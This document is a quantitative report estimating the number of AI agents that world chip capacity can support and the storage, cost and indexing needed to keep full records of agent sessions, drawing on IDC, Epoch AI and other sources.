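Companies also use chips for work other than running models. If every owner devoted 44% of its capacity to running models, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, the estimate would fall from 220 million to about 97 million, assuming none of that capacity went to chatbots. Epoch AI's power estimate also assumes that every chip draws its maximum rated power, while Artificial Analysis measures the power chips actually draw, which is usually less. Multiplying the two figures therefore overstates the number of agents.

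However, DeepSeek V4 Pro is a large model, and a company that wants an agent to sort its email may choose one that needs far less computing. The figure of 220 million is therefore best read as a limit on agents doing demanding work such as coding, and the number of simple agents could be higher.

The nearer-term market forecasts fall well within these limits. IDC forecasts a billion agents, each taking 217 actions a day. If they worked at the pace of Zhu and colleagues' coding agents, about one tool call every 24 seconds, only about 60 million would need to run at a time. If 220 million agents worked at that pace all day, they would take about 800 billion actions.

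### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Computing power measures how fast chips do arithmetic, but agents also depend on how fast chips read long conversations from memory. Epoch AI's index for running models, listed under its *AI chips*, accounts for memory and the links between chips, both of which have improved quickly.

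If the 220 million grew 4.6-fold during 2026, it would reach about a billion by the end of the year; with 2.6-fold growth, it would reach 570 million. An estimate based on individual sites gives a similar scale. The 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the tracked sites' share of world AI computing power at 44% in September, when there were 86 of them. Scaling up by that share gives roughly 36 gigawatts of equipment worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI chips take about 40% of the power in such a data centre, which would mean 17 to 21 gigawatts for the chips. At the GB300's efficiency, the ceiling would now be between 1 and 1.3 billion agents.

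The next chips should raise it again. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system does over ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation. Three months earlier, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a gain of up to thirtyfold over the GB300, based on Nvidia's own measurements. The lower figure is safer for planning because it comes from an industry benchmark, but both are Nvidia's accounts of its own product, and a "best case" can be far from typical.

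At ten times the GB300's efficiency, a megawatt would support 614,000 agents running at once. Huawei forecasts 900 billion agents by 2035. If they all ran at once, their chips would need nearly 1,500 gigawatts, over 120 times the power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If each worked for 15 minutes a day, spread evenly over the day, about 9.4 billion would be running at a time, and their chips would need about 15 gigawatts. Computing capacity therefore doesn't rule out Huawei's forecast, but most of those agents would have to be idle most of the time.

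### The AI 2027 forecast so far

Forecasts of chip supply have been more accurate than one might expect. In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted how much AI computing power the world would have, counted in H100s, and how much electricity it would need. The forecast was made for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the actual total, and Epoch AI has estimated growth during 2025.

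| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100s | Over 15 million H100s |
| Growth during 2025 | 2.1-fold | About threefold |
| Power for AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
| Yearly growth at the leading company | 3.4-fold | About fourfold (OpenAI) |

The forecast for total computing power was close, partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean estimated that the world had chips equivalent to 8.5 million H100s at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply about five million, followed by faster growth than Dean forecast. Dean expects 40 million by the end of 2026. A stock of 15 million at the end of 2025, growing at Epoch AI's latest rate of 2.6-fold a year, would reach 39 million by then.

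The power forecast was too low by half. Dean allowed 750 watts for each H100's worth of computing, including cooling and other overheads, but Epoch AI's totals work out to about 2,000 watts. Estimating the number of agents from a power forecast therefore requires knowing how much computing the forecaster expects from each gigawatt.

### Token use is growing faster than capacity

Agents' token use on OpenRouter rose 14-fold between February and August 2026, according to figures Zheng and Yang cite, which means it doubled about every seven weeks. Capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year takes over five months to double. Some groups are increasing their use even faster. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent usage was recently doubling about every month.

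Use can grow faster than capacity for a while because agents started with a small share of the total and have taken over chips that once served chatbots. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that run AI models. Token counts can also exaggerate the work done, because a service may count earlier text again at every step even though reusing the saved results takes little computing. And some of OpenRouter's growth may come from customers who previously used other services.

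But agents cannot take a growing share of the chips forever. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, and concluded that a shortage was probably near. It expected prices for the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already lowered some customers' usage limits at busy times. Once there is a shortage, growth in agent use depends mainly on the supply of chips and how efficiently companies use them.

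Several things could slow that supply. Dean expected the main bottlenecks through 2027 to be high-speed memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. After that, a shortage of factory capacity for the chips themselves could cut yearly growth in chip production from 65% to about 25%. The forecast also required spending on AI data centres to rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2027, which investors may not be willing to sustain.

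Electricity is a more disputed limit. Quartz (2026) reports a forecast by 451 Research, part of S&P Global, that US data centres' demand for grid power will rise from 75.8 gigawatts in 2026 to 134.4 gigawatts in 2030. That is about 15% a year, so for AI computing power to keep doubling every year, most of the growth will have to come from better chips or from power outside the US grid. Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think.

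### More capacity may not mean more agents

Companies can use extra capacity to run more agents or to make each agent think for longer. Koparkar cites OpenRouter data showing that agent work already consumes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Suppose a model reasons more carefully and takes an hour over a task that used to take ten minutes. If it writes at the same speed, the chips can run about as many agents at once as before, but by Little's law those agents will finish only a sixth as many sessions a day. The number running at once may even fall, because longer sessions take up more memory.

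Companies may also pay for speed. Dean expected that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company would be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its computing power. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. It would take about 22 million agents writing 30 tokens a second to produce the same amount of text.

The number of agents therefore depends heavily on how their owners choose to run them. The total amount of text also depends on those choices, though less directly. For anyone who has to store the records, the amount of text produced per gigawatt is probably more useful than the number of agents.

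## Measuring how much data the world creates and how much it keeps

Agents' records will compete for storage with everything else that people and companies want to keep. The best-known figures on the world's data come from IDC, which publishes two measures. The Global DataSphere is the amount of data the world creates in a year, and the Global StorageSphere is the world's total storage capacity. The DataSphere is now about 20 times as large as the StorageSphere, so the choice between them greatly affects any comparison.

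### What the DataSphere counts

IDC's DataSphere measures how much data the world creates, captures, replicates and consumes each year (IDC, 2025). Captured data includes camera footage and sensor readings. Replicated and consumed data consists of copies, some of which exist only while somebody is looking at them. A single file can therefore count many times. A popular cat meme, for example, might count a million times, according to Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says*.

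Much of the rest disappears almost at once. *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018) notes that some sensor data lasts only milliseconds. It also estimates that a self-driving car can create over three terabytes of data an hour, largely from its cameras.

Agents could add a lot to the DataSphere without needing much storage. Codex resends the whole conversation at every step, so if IDC counts each transmission, it could count the same text hundreds of times in one session.

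Larini's *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, a set of slides by IDC's chief executive, puts the DataSphere at 6.9 petabytes a second in 2025 and forecasts 17.1 petabytes a second in 2029. A year has about 31.54 million seconds, which gives:

- 2025: 6.9 PB × 31.54 million = about 218 ZB
- 2029: 17.1 PB × 31.54 million = about 539 ZB

That is growth of about 25% a year. A newer IDC forecast puts the total at 274.4 ZB in 2026 and 718.5 ZB in 2030, with growth of 26.9% a year. Working back from 2030 at that rate gives 218 ZB in 2025, so the two forecasts start from the same figure and differ only slightly after that.

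Business data is growing by 31.1% a year and consumer data by 13.5%. If both rates apply from 2025, the share of data created by businesses and other organisations will rise from about 71% that year to about 83% in 2030.

Larini's slides also state that only a tenth of the data created is original, though they don't define "original". In 2026 that tenth would be about 27 ZB, still twice the world's storage capacity, so the world couldn't keep everything even if it removed the duplicates.

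### The forecast of 175 ZB by 2025

In 2018, Reinsel and colleagues forecast that the DataSphere would grow from 33 ZB that year to 175 ZB in 2025. IDC's current figure for 2025 is 218 ZB, about a quarter higher. The forecast therefore doesn't seem exaggerated, although Seagate, which makes hard disks, sponsored the paper.

Most of the gap had opened by 2020. The forecast implied about 53 ZB for that year, but IDC later estimated 64.2 ZB, according to FutureCIO. Growth since then has averaged about 28% a year, close to the rate the forecast implied. Changes in IDC's categories may explain some of the difference. Nobody can measure the total directly, so this compares IDC's forecast with its own later estimate.

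Datanami and other outlets gave the forecast growth rate as 61% a year, which is wrong. The correct calculation is

(175 ÷ 33)^(1/7) − 1 = 0.269, or about 27% a year.

At 61% a year, 33 ZB would have grown to about 925 ZB by 2025. The mistake may have come from using the wrong number of years, since growth of 26.9% a year comes to 61% over two years. It would matter for planning, because applying 61% annual growth to the 218 ZB of 2025 gives about 2,400 ZB in 2030, more than three times IDC's forecast. Datanami's article also puts the storage industry's shipments over seven years at 42 ZB of capacity, while the paper itself puts them at just over 22 ZB.

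### How much storage exists

IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) covers the three parts of the StorageSphere, which are the installed storage capacity, the amount of data on it and the space still free. IDC estimates the installed capacity by adding up the storage put into use over several years and subtracting devices that have failed or otherwise left service, according to I-Connect007's *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019).

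IDC puts installed storage capacity at about 13 ZB in 2026 and expects more than 26 ZB in 2030. The amount of data stored must be lower, since some capacity is empty. Capacity is growing about 19% a year, more slowly than data creation. The data created in a year will rise from 21 times installed capacity in 2026 to about 27 times in 2030.

IDC's 2018 forecast for data creation was too low, but its early forecasts for storage were too high. In 2019 it expected 11.7 ZB of storage capacity by 2023. IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* later put capacity at 7.9 ZB in 2021, and steady growth from there to 13 ZB in 2026 would mean only about 9.6 ZB in 2023. Reinsel and colleagues expected organisations to have 13.6 ZB in 2025, over 80% of the world total, which implies a total of up to 17 ZB. In 2026 the total is still only about 13 ZB.

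Storage may not expand to fit the data. Capacity grew by about 10% a year between 2021 and 2026, so even IDC's forecast of 19% a year requires growth to speed up. Adam Wright, who leads IDC's research on both measures, has blamed the slow growth on supply problems, changing business priorities and operating constraints.

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López used a similar method in a 2011 paper in *Science* to measure storage from 1986 to 2007. They added up the capacity of 60 technologies, including paper, videotape and hard disks. To compare a book with a disk, they converted everything to the number of bytes it would take up with the best available compression. They found that the world could store about 295 exabytes in 2007, and that the total had grown by 23% a year. IDC's 13 ZB is 44 times as much, or growth of about 22% a year since 2007. The comparison is rough because IDC counts the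 capacity of digital devices and doesn't adjust for compression in the same way.

### How much new data people keep

IDC found that less than 2% of the data created in 2020, or at most 1.3 ZB, was kept into 2021, according to FutureCIO. People created the rest only to look at it briefly, or stored it for a while and then overwrote it.

Storage sales provide a rough check on that percentage. In *Like Nothing We've Ever Seen Before*, the independent analyst Monroe (2025) estimates how much storage manufacturers ship for company and cloud data centres, excluding phones, PCs and other consumer devices. He puts 70% of 2025 shipments at about 1.4 ZB, so the total was about 2 ZB. If the owners had filled all of it with data created that year, they would have kept about 0.9% of the 218 ZB. They could have kept somewhat more by deleting old files or using consumer devices, but the share would still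 have been tiny.

Most of the DataSphere is copies and momentary sensor readings, so people can keep a low share of it without throwing away records they need. The share of agents' records that companies keep could be much higher. IDC notes that companies tend to store only the final versions of what AI systems write, but that they often underestimate the size of the logs, which agents make longer and more detailed.

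Monroe gives shares for each type of storage in 2024, when total shipments came to about 1.7 ZB:

| Type of storage | Share of shipments | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 65.7% | 1,100 EB |
| Flash drives | 18.2% | 310 EB |
| Tape | 16.1% | 280 EB |

The tape figure assumes that users compress their data to 40% of its original size. Without compression, the tapes would hold about 110 EB. The assumption is reasonable for logs, because text usually compresses well.

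Tape may matter more for agents' records than its share suggests. Monroe estimates that about 70% of the data on new storage becomes an archive within 60 days, meaning that people rarely use it but still want access to it. Tape held only about a fifth of this archive data in 2024, and most of the rest was on disks, which cost more and use more power. Old agent logs would fit this definition of an archive well, although finding one session takes much longer on tape than on disk.

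Monroe expects shipments to grow by about 25% a year until 2030, up from 16.4% a year between 2020 and 2025. That would bring them to about 6 ZB in 2030. He reports strong disagreement about whether the makers of disks and flash drives can and will invest enough to meet demand.

### The storage shortage of 2026

Manufacturers are shipping much more storage than a year ago and still cannot meet demand. Seagate shipped 218 EB of hard disks in the quarter to June 2026, 34% more than a year earlier, according to Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*. Data centres took 195 EB of that. The 218 EB total is about three-quarters of all the storage that Hilbert and López found in the world in 2007.

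Western Digital, another large disk maker, had sold almost all of its 2026 production by February. TechRadar's *We're pretty much sold out for calendar 2026* reports that the company had firm orders from its seven largest customers and longer contracts with some of them, two for 2027 and one for 2028. Cloud companies provide about 89% of its revenue and consumers 5%.

AI is a major cause of the shortage, though not the only one. Seagate attributes its growth to cloud companies and says that AI is adding to existing demand, for example from video. Lagonsin's *AI drives enterprise storage demand as data piles up* (2026) reports an IDC survey in which 94.7% of organisations had stored more data in the past year because of AI. Western Digital published the survey, which covered only people responsible for AI systems or storage. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), citing the Japanese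 newspaper *Nikkei*, also mentions strong demand from Chinese PC makers and reports that contract prices for hard disks had risen for five quarters in a row.

Seagate's accounts suggest that prices are rising because of scarcity rather than the cost of making disks. Its revenue per terabyte was about $16.50 in the June quarter, up from about $15 a year earlier. Over the same period, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 37.4% to 52.3%, which implies that production costs fell from about $9.40 per terabyte to $7.90. These are averages across everything Seagate sells, but a 10% rise in price alongside a 16% fall in cost is hard to explain without a shortage.

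Smaller buyers have seen much larger increases. ITC.ua's *Western Digital распродала все запасы жестких дисков на 2026 год* reports that the prices of many hard disk models rose by an average of 46% between September 2025 and February 2026. Complete storage systems, which combine drives with the hardware and software to run them, have also become more expensive. IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* (2026) puts their average price at $290 per terabyte in the first quarter of 2026 and $390 in the second. These systems contain a lot of flash and other memory chips, which are also in short supply.

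IDC expects companies to spend 22.8% more on these systems in 2026 but to get less capacity than in 2025. Yezhkova and Seminara (2026), also of IDC, found price rises in systems of every type, including those that use only hard disks. They think some customers are buying early because they expect prices to rise further, which worsens the shortage for everyone else. IDC expects prices to stay high until at least the second half of 2027. From 2028, new production capacity should stop prices from rising further, but IDC doesn't expect it to bring them down.

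### Figures for sizing agents' records

The first table combines IDC's forecasts of data and storage with Monroe's forecast of shipments. He made it in August 2025, before the worst of the shortage.

| | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Data created in the year | 274 ZB | 719 ZB |
| Installed storage capacity | 13 ZB | Over 26 ZB |
| New storage shipped to company and cloud data centres | 2.5 ZB | 6 ZB |

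Prices depend heavily on the type of storage and on who is buying it.

| Type of storage | Price per terabyte in 2026 | How to arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disks for data centres | About $15 | Seagate's data centre revenue divided by the capacity it shipped there |
| Flash drives | About $240 | 16 times the price of hard disks |
| Complete storage systems | $390 | Average price in the second quarter |

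The flash price is the least certain. ITC.ua reports that flash drives cost over 16 times as much as equivalent hard disks in February, but that ratio may not hold for customers who buy in bulk. Monroe says tape is a very cheap alternative for data that people rarely need.

The hard disk price covers only the disks. An owner also has to pay for servers, electricity, buildings and backup copies. Monroe assumes that data centres replace their storage every five years, so keeping a terabyte for ten years would mean buying the disk space twice. IDC put the cost of the 7.9 ZB installed in 2021 at $370 billion, an average across all storage of about $47 per terabyte, which is between the extremes in the table.

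At $15 per terabyte, the disks for one zettabyte would cost $15 billion, less than 4% of Dean's $400 billion estimate of spending on AI data centres in 2025. Getting the disks would be harder than paying for them, because a zettabyte is about 40% of the storage that Monroe expected manufacturers to ship to data centres in 2026, and large cloud companies have already reserved much of the supply.

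## Working out how much storage agent records would need

The storage that agents' records need each day depends on four numbers:

storage per day = agents × actions per agent × bytes per action ÷ compression

Compression is how many times smaller the records become when software removes repetition. It is 1 for records saved as they are. The total on disk is then the daily amount multiplied by the number of days the records are kept.

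### Starting from the number of actions

IDC forecasts a billion agents in 2029, each taking 217 actions a day. If every action leaves a one-kilobyte event record, the records come to 217 terabytes a day, which would fit on eight large hard disks.

A kilobyte is a reasonable size for an event record. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the model wrote 214 tokens in a typical step, or about 860 bytes, including its reasoning. A one-kilobyte record could therefore hold most commands in full. When an agent writes a long file, the record could hold only a shortened version of the text or a fingerprint of it.

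Saving the whole request behind each action takes more than a hundred times as much storage. In the coding sessions that Artificial Analysis uses to test chips, requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000. At four bytes a token, the average request is 108 kilobytes, so 217 billion requests a day add up to about 23 petabytes.

Even that may be too low for everyday coding work, because real users often keep a session going through many requests. In Zhu and colleagues' data, developers made 432,510 tool calls and their agents read 54.9 billion tokens of input. This works out to about 127,000 tokens per call, nearly five times the test average.

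A middle option is to save each piece of text once, when it first appears. The conversations in Zhu and colleagues' data grew by an average of about 1,800 tokens per step. Steps averaged 1.2 tool calls, so that is roughly 1,500 tokens, or 6 kilobytes, per call.

| What is saved for each action | Size | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event record | 1 KB | 217 TB | 79 PB |
| New text only | 6 KB | 1.3 PB | 475 PB |
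| Whole request, test sessions | 108 KB | 23 PB | 8.6 EB |
| Whole request, Zhu and colleagues' sessions | 510 KB | 110 PB | 40 EB |

Monroe's forecast implies that manufacturers will ship nearly 5 zettabytes of storage to data centres in 2029. The records in the last row would take up 0.8% of that, and those in the first row about 0.002%. All four rows assume that IDC's "action" is a single tool call. If it is a whole task with 17 calls, the figure in every row would be 17 times as large, and the last row would need about 14% of the year's new storage.

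### Starting from the machines

Zheng and Yang approach the problem from the other end. Instead of counting agents, they work out how much text a large data centre could process in a day if it logged everything. Their site uses one gigawatt of power and has a million H100 chips, all fully busy:

- 1 million chips × 2,000 output tokens a second = 2 billion output tokens a second
- 50 input tokens for each output token = 100 billion input tokens a second
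- 102 billion tokens × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds = about 35 petabytes a day

So a single site would produce more than the 23 petabytes a day just calculated for all the world's business agents. By the end of 2025 the world had chips equivalent to 15 million H100s, which on the same assumptions would process about 530 petabytes a day, more than 20 times the estimate based on business agents.

Some of that gap is expected, because IDC leaves out personal agents and calculating from hardware gives an upper limit. But several of Zheng and Yang's assumptions also look wrong.

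A million H100s is too many for one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or about 640,000 H100s per gigawatt.

Fifty input tokens per output token is too few for long sessions. The paper cites Together AI's *Benchmarking inference at scale* (2026) for this ratio, but that page describes a typical coding request as 80,000 to 100,000 tokens in and about 450 out, or roughly 200 to 1. Other measurements mostly agree with the higher figure:

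| Source | Input tokens per output token |
|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, all sessions | 294 |
| Quilici and colleagues, median request | 213 |
| Together AI, typical request | About 200 |
| Zheng and Yang's assumption | 50 |

The ratio of input to output tokens can fall below 50 for short jobs. In *TraceLite*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 100 small repair tasks from a standard coding test. It used about 251,000 input tokens and 6,500 output tokens per task, a ratio of 38.

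Correcting only the ratio of input to output tokens would make the estimate worse, because the chips could not process that many tokens. Zheng and Yang describe 2,000 output tokens a second as conservative, but at 50 input tokens per output token, each H100 would have to process 102,000 tokens a second. vLLM (2026), the team that makes a widely used program for running models, measured lower rates on much newer chips, using recorded coding sessions. Each chip processed 83,000 tokens a second with DeepSeek V4 Pro, 70,000 with MiniMax M3 and only 11,800 with Kimi K3, a larger model. These totals include input, output and repeated text that the chips had already processed.

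An H100 would be far slower than the GB300 used in vLLM's DeepSeek test. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that a GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as an H200. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so an H100 running DeepSeek V4 Pro could probably process no more than about 10,000 tokens a second. At 200 input tokens for each output token, it would write about 50 tokens a second rather than 2,000.

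The remaining assumptions matter less. Four bytes per token is a fair average for English text, and an error there would change the result by tens of percent, not by a factor of ten. Full use around the clock is unrealistic but acceptable in an upper limit.

With 640,000 H100s at 10,000 tokens a second, the site would process about 2 petabytes a day instead of 35. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that recorded the sessions in vLLM's test, runs over 1,000 chips on about two megawatts, which suggests that a new site could run about 500,000 chips per gigawatt. If those 500,000 chips were all GB300s, they would process about 14 petabytes a day with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2 petabytes with Kimi K3. Zheng and Yang's figure of 35 petabytes is therefore too high by a factor of 2.5 to 17, depending on the chips and the model.

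Actual traffic is lower still. In May, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. At four bytes each, that is 1.7 petabytes a day, including chatbots and AI summaries in search engines. Traffic was growing about tenfold a year, so it may be nearer 7 petabytes a day by now.

Google's figures are on a similar scale. *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company's model services process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 180 terabytes of text a day. O'Shei thinks a significant part of this comes from Google's own products, such as Search, so the total is a poor guide to how much agents do.

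### Most of the text is repeated

All the figures for whole requests count the same text many times. Suppose a session has 200 turns and each adds 500 tokens. The first request contains 500 tokens, the second 1,000, and the last 100,000. A program that logs every request in full will save

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × 200 × 201 ÷ 2 = about 10 million tokens,

of which only 100,000 are new. In general, logging *n* equal turns this way saves (*n* + 1)/2 times as much text as the session contains. The waste grows with the length of the session, and a session that is twice as long needs four times the storage.

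Real sessions are about as repetitive as this example. The 54.9 billion input tokens in Zhu and colleagues' data would take up about 220 gigabytes if saved in full. But the conversations grew by only about 600 million tokens, which would take up 2.4 gigabytes, around a ninetieth as much.

Helper agents add to the repetition. vLLM reports that 44% of the sessions in its test used at least one helper, and those sessions typically started four. Some helpers begin with a copy of the main agent's conversation, so a log of whole requests would save that conversation again for each of these helpers.

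Ordinary compression software can remove much of this. Zheng and Yang exported data from the AI service they run and used Zstandard, a free and widely used program, to compress it to a twentieth of its size. The compression built into PostgreSQL, the database that held the data, reduced it by less than half.

The difference comes from how much data each program searches for repetition. Databases usually compress one small block at a time, so they miss a message that appears again in another block. A general-purpose program can search a much longer stretch of data and replace later copies with short references to the first. But someone who wants one request may then have to unpack a lot of other data to get it.

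Twentyfold compression would reduce the 23 petabytes a day for IDC's agents to about 1.2, close to the 1.3 petabytes of new text in the table, though the two figures are not fully comparable because they come from different kinds of session. If the new text were also compressed, to the 40% of original size that tape makers assume for their customers' data, it would take up about half a petabyte a day.

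### When agents edit their own history

Saving only the new text works if each request is the previous one with text added to the end. But agents often summarise old messages, shorten long tool results and edit earlier text. Zheng and Yang saw such changes in 80% of their sessions and conclude that a log cannot store only the newest turn.

A second measurement in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the first. Of 5,951 sampled sessions, 3,794 never forked, meaning their history never split into more than one version. If every edit to earlier text caused a fork, at most 36% of the sampled sessions could have been edited, not 80%. The sample may have included only sessions without such edits, since the paper introduces it with the words "for clean sessions", but the caption of the accompanying chart gives the 80% figure for what seems to be the same data. The paper does not explain the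 difference, so it is safer to treat the two as separate measures.

About a third of the sessions forked, and they accounted for over 80% of all versions, which works out to at least seven versions each. A system that saved every version from the beginning would use most of its space on these sessions.

Edits were much less common in Zhu and colleagues' data. In 9.7% of sessions, a summary replaced the history, and the conversation got shorter at 0.4% of steps in Claude Code and 3.4% in Codex. These figures would not include edits that left the conversation the same length or longer.

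At that rate, a system could still save most of the space by recording only what is new at each step and copying the whole conversation only when an edit has shortened it. An average Codex request was about 122,000 tokens, so copying 3.4% of requests in full would add an average of about 4,200 tokens per step to the 1,800 new tokens. The total of about 6,000 is a twentieth of what full logging would need.

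A better method is to save each message once and store every request as a list of the messages it contained. After an edit, the system saves only the changed message and a new list. An investigator can then rebuild exactly what the model read at any step, which matters if the agent broke a rule because a summary had left that rule out.

Such edits will probably become more common because they save money. Xiao and colleagues' tool reduced the agent's input by a third by deleting duplicated results, clearing old ones after the agent had changed the code, and turning others into compact images. These edits make each request smaller, but fewer requests then simply extend the one before.

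### What the remaining text consists of

When each message is counted once, most of the text in agent records comes from tools. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026) gives token counts on this basis for 876 coding sessions. The counts imply an average of about 47,000 tokens, or 190 kilobytes, per session. The agents wrote only about 6% of this, and most of the rest was tool results.

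Much of that material already exists elsewhere. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, 70% of tool calls were for finding and reading the relevant code. If a company keeps every version of its code, a log could record which version of a file the agent read instead of copying the file. This would not work for web pages or live databases, which may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

Tool results also repeat some text. Xiao and colleagues found that 42% of them shared at least one line with another result in the same session. In one case, an agent asked for a list of its changes twice without editing anything in between, and got the same list both times. But among results with any text in common, the median pair shared only about 6% of their lines, so removing duplicated lines would save much less storage than removing repeated conversations.

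### Scaling up to all the world's AI chips

vLLM's measurements can also give an upper limit for the world. At the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of all AI computing power. If each handled 83,000 tokens a second, they would process about 98 petabytes of text a day. The other 60% was equivalent to about nine million H100s, which at 10,000 tokens a second would add a little over 30 petabytes. The total is about 130 petabytes a day.

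The next table compares this with the other estimates and with the 2.5 zettabytes of new data centre storage that Monroe expected for 2026.

| Estimate, with every request saved in full | Per day | Per year | Share of new storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual traffic in spring 2026 | 1.7 PB | 0.6 EB | 0.03% |
| All chips at measured speeds | 130 PB | 47 EB | 2% |
| All chips on Zheng and Yang's assumptions | 530 PB | 190 EB | 8% |

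Even the last row is less than 0.1% of the 274 zettabytes of data that IDC expects the world to create in 2026. Comparing it with new storage is a stricter test, and twentyfold compression would bring the last row down to 0.4% of new storage.

The large gap between the first two rows probably has several causes. Companies use many of their chips for training and experiments, and some chips sit idle. The leading companies' models may also be slower to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro. If they were as slow as Kimi K3, the upper limit would be about 18 petabytes a day. And a chatbot's requests contain more new text, which takes far more computing than text the chips have already processed.

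Agents' share of the world's storage could rise quickly. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, but Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because the move to the newest generation of chips was an unusually large step. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier.

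Suppose capacity grows 3.3-fold a year from the end of 2025, while storage shipments grow by 25%. Full logging of every chip's maximum output would then need all the new data centre storage in the world by about the end of 2029. Twentyfold compression would delay that by about three years. Few trends of this kind last that long, and real traffic is far below the maximum, so this is not a forecast. But it suggests that a company logging every request in full should remove the repetition from its logs before its usage grows much further.

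### The price of a year of records

Storing a year of event records for IDC's billion agents would cost $1.2 million on hard disks, at $15 per terabyte, or $31 million on complete storage systems, at $390 per terabyte. Saving every 108-kilobyte request would cost $130 million on hard disks or $3.3 billion on complete systems. IDC puts the cost of running the agents at over $68 billion a year, so even the most expensive option would add only about 5%. IDC's cost estimate is doubtful, though, and a comparison based on measured costs is more reliable.

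Zhu and colleagues estimate that their developers' usage would have cost about $40,400 at list prices, or 9 cents per tool call. Storing all 220 gigabytes of requests on a complete storage system would cost $86, about 0.2% of the total usage cost. Storing only the new text would cost less than a dollar.

Storage takes a larger share when the model is cheap to run. vLLM gives the hourly cost of the chips in its tests, including the cost of buying and operating them, which makes it possible to price an hour of logging with every request saved in full:

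| Model | Chips, per hour | Text logged per hour | Hard disks | Complete storage system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $27.72 | 14.3 GB | $0.22 | $5.59 |
| MiniMax M3 | $4.52 | 2.0 GB | $0.03 | $0.79 |
| Kimi K3 | $36.96 | 2.7 GB | $0.04 | $1.06 |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a complete storage system adds 20% to the cost of the chips. The chips can reuse their earlier work on repeated text, but a log that saves whole requests stores that text again every time. With twentyfold compression, the extra cost falls to about 1%.

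A customer of a leading AI company would hardly notice the difference. vLLM calculates that the work in the DeepSeek test would have cost about $2,900 an hour with Anthropic's Opus 5, and $5.59 is 0.2% of that.

These are purchase prices for a single copy, and keeping a backup doubles them.

### Taking in, indexing and searching the records

Disk space may cost less than processing the records. IDC's 217 billion actions a day average 2.5 million a second, and software has to receive each record, check it, match it to its session and store it where someone can find it.

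The design of this software greatly affects the cost. Zheng and Yang describe how ClickHouse, a database company, improved its own logging platform. The platform holds over 100 petabytes, more than the event records IDC's billion agents would produce in a year. ClickHouse found that a standard logging tool used a lot of processing power just to read records and convert them to another format. After replacing that step, the company could take in 20 times as much data with less than a tenth of the processing power.

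Agents' records are harder to organise than ordinary logs. Requests do not always carry a session number, so the system may have to match them by comparing their text. It also can't detect when a session is over. Zheng and Yang saw gaps of hours or days between requests in the same session, and a few sessions lasted for weeks. Closing a session too early splits it in two, but waiting too long means keeping track of a huge number of inactive sessions.

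Sorting every record on arrival makes later searches easier, but the company has to do that work even for the many records nobody will look at. If it leaves the records unsorted, each search takes more work. A 30-terabyte disk that reads 250 megabytes a second takes 33 hours to read in full, so searching full disks without an index could take more than a day, even if all of them are read at once.

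Different searches also need the data arranged in different ways. An investigator replaying a session needs all of it in one place. An analyst counting how often agents used a certain tool needs that one field from millions of sessions and none of the text. Tracing a mistake to its origin means following links from one record to another. Zheng and Yang argue that no single arrangement suits all three, so a system that has to do them all quickly will probably need extra indexes or copies.

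An index can be larger than the text it covers. Software that searches by meaning typically turns each passage into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists. A passage of 500 tokens takes up about 2 kilobytes. A list of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each takes up 4 kilobytes, twice as much. Shorter lists or less precise numbers take up less space but make the search somewhat less accurate.

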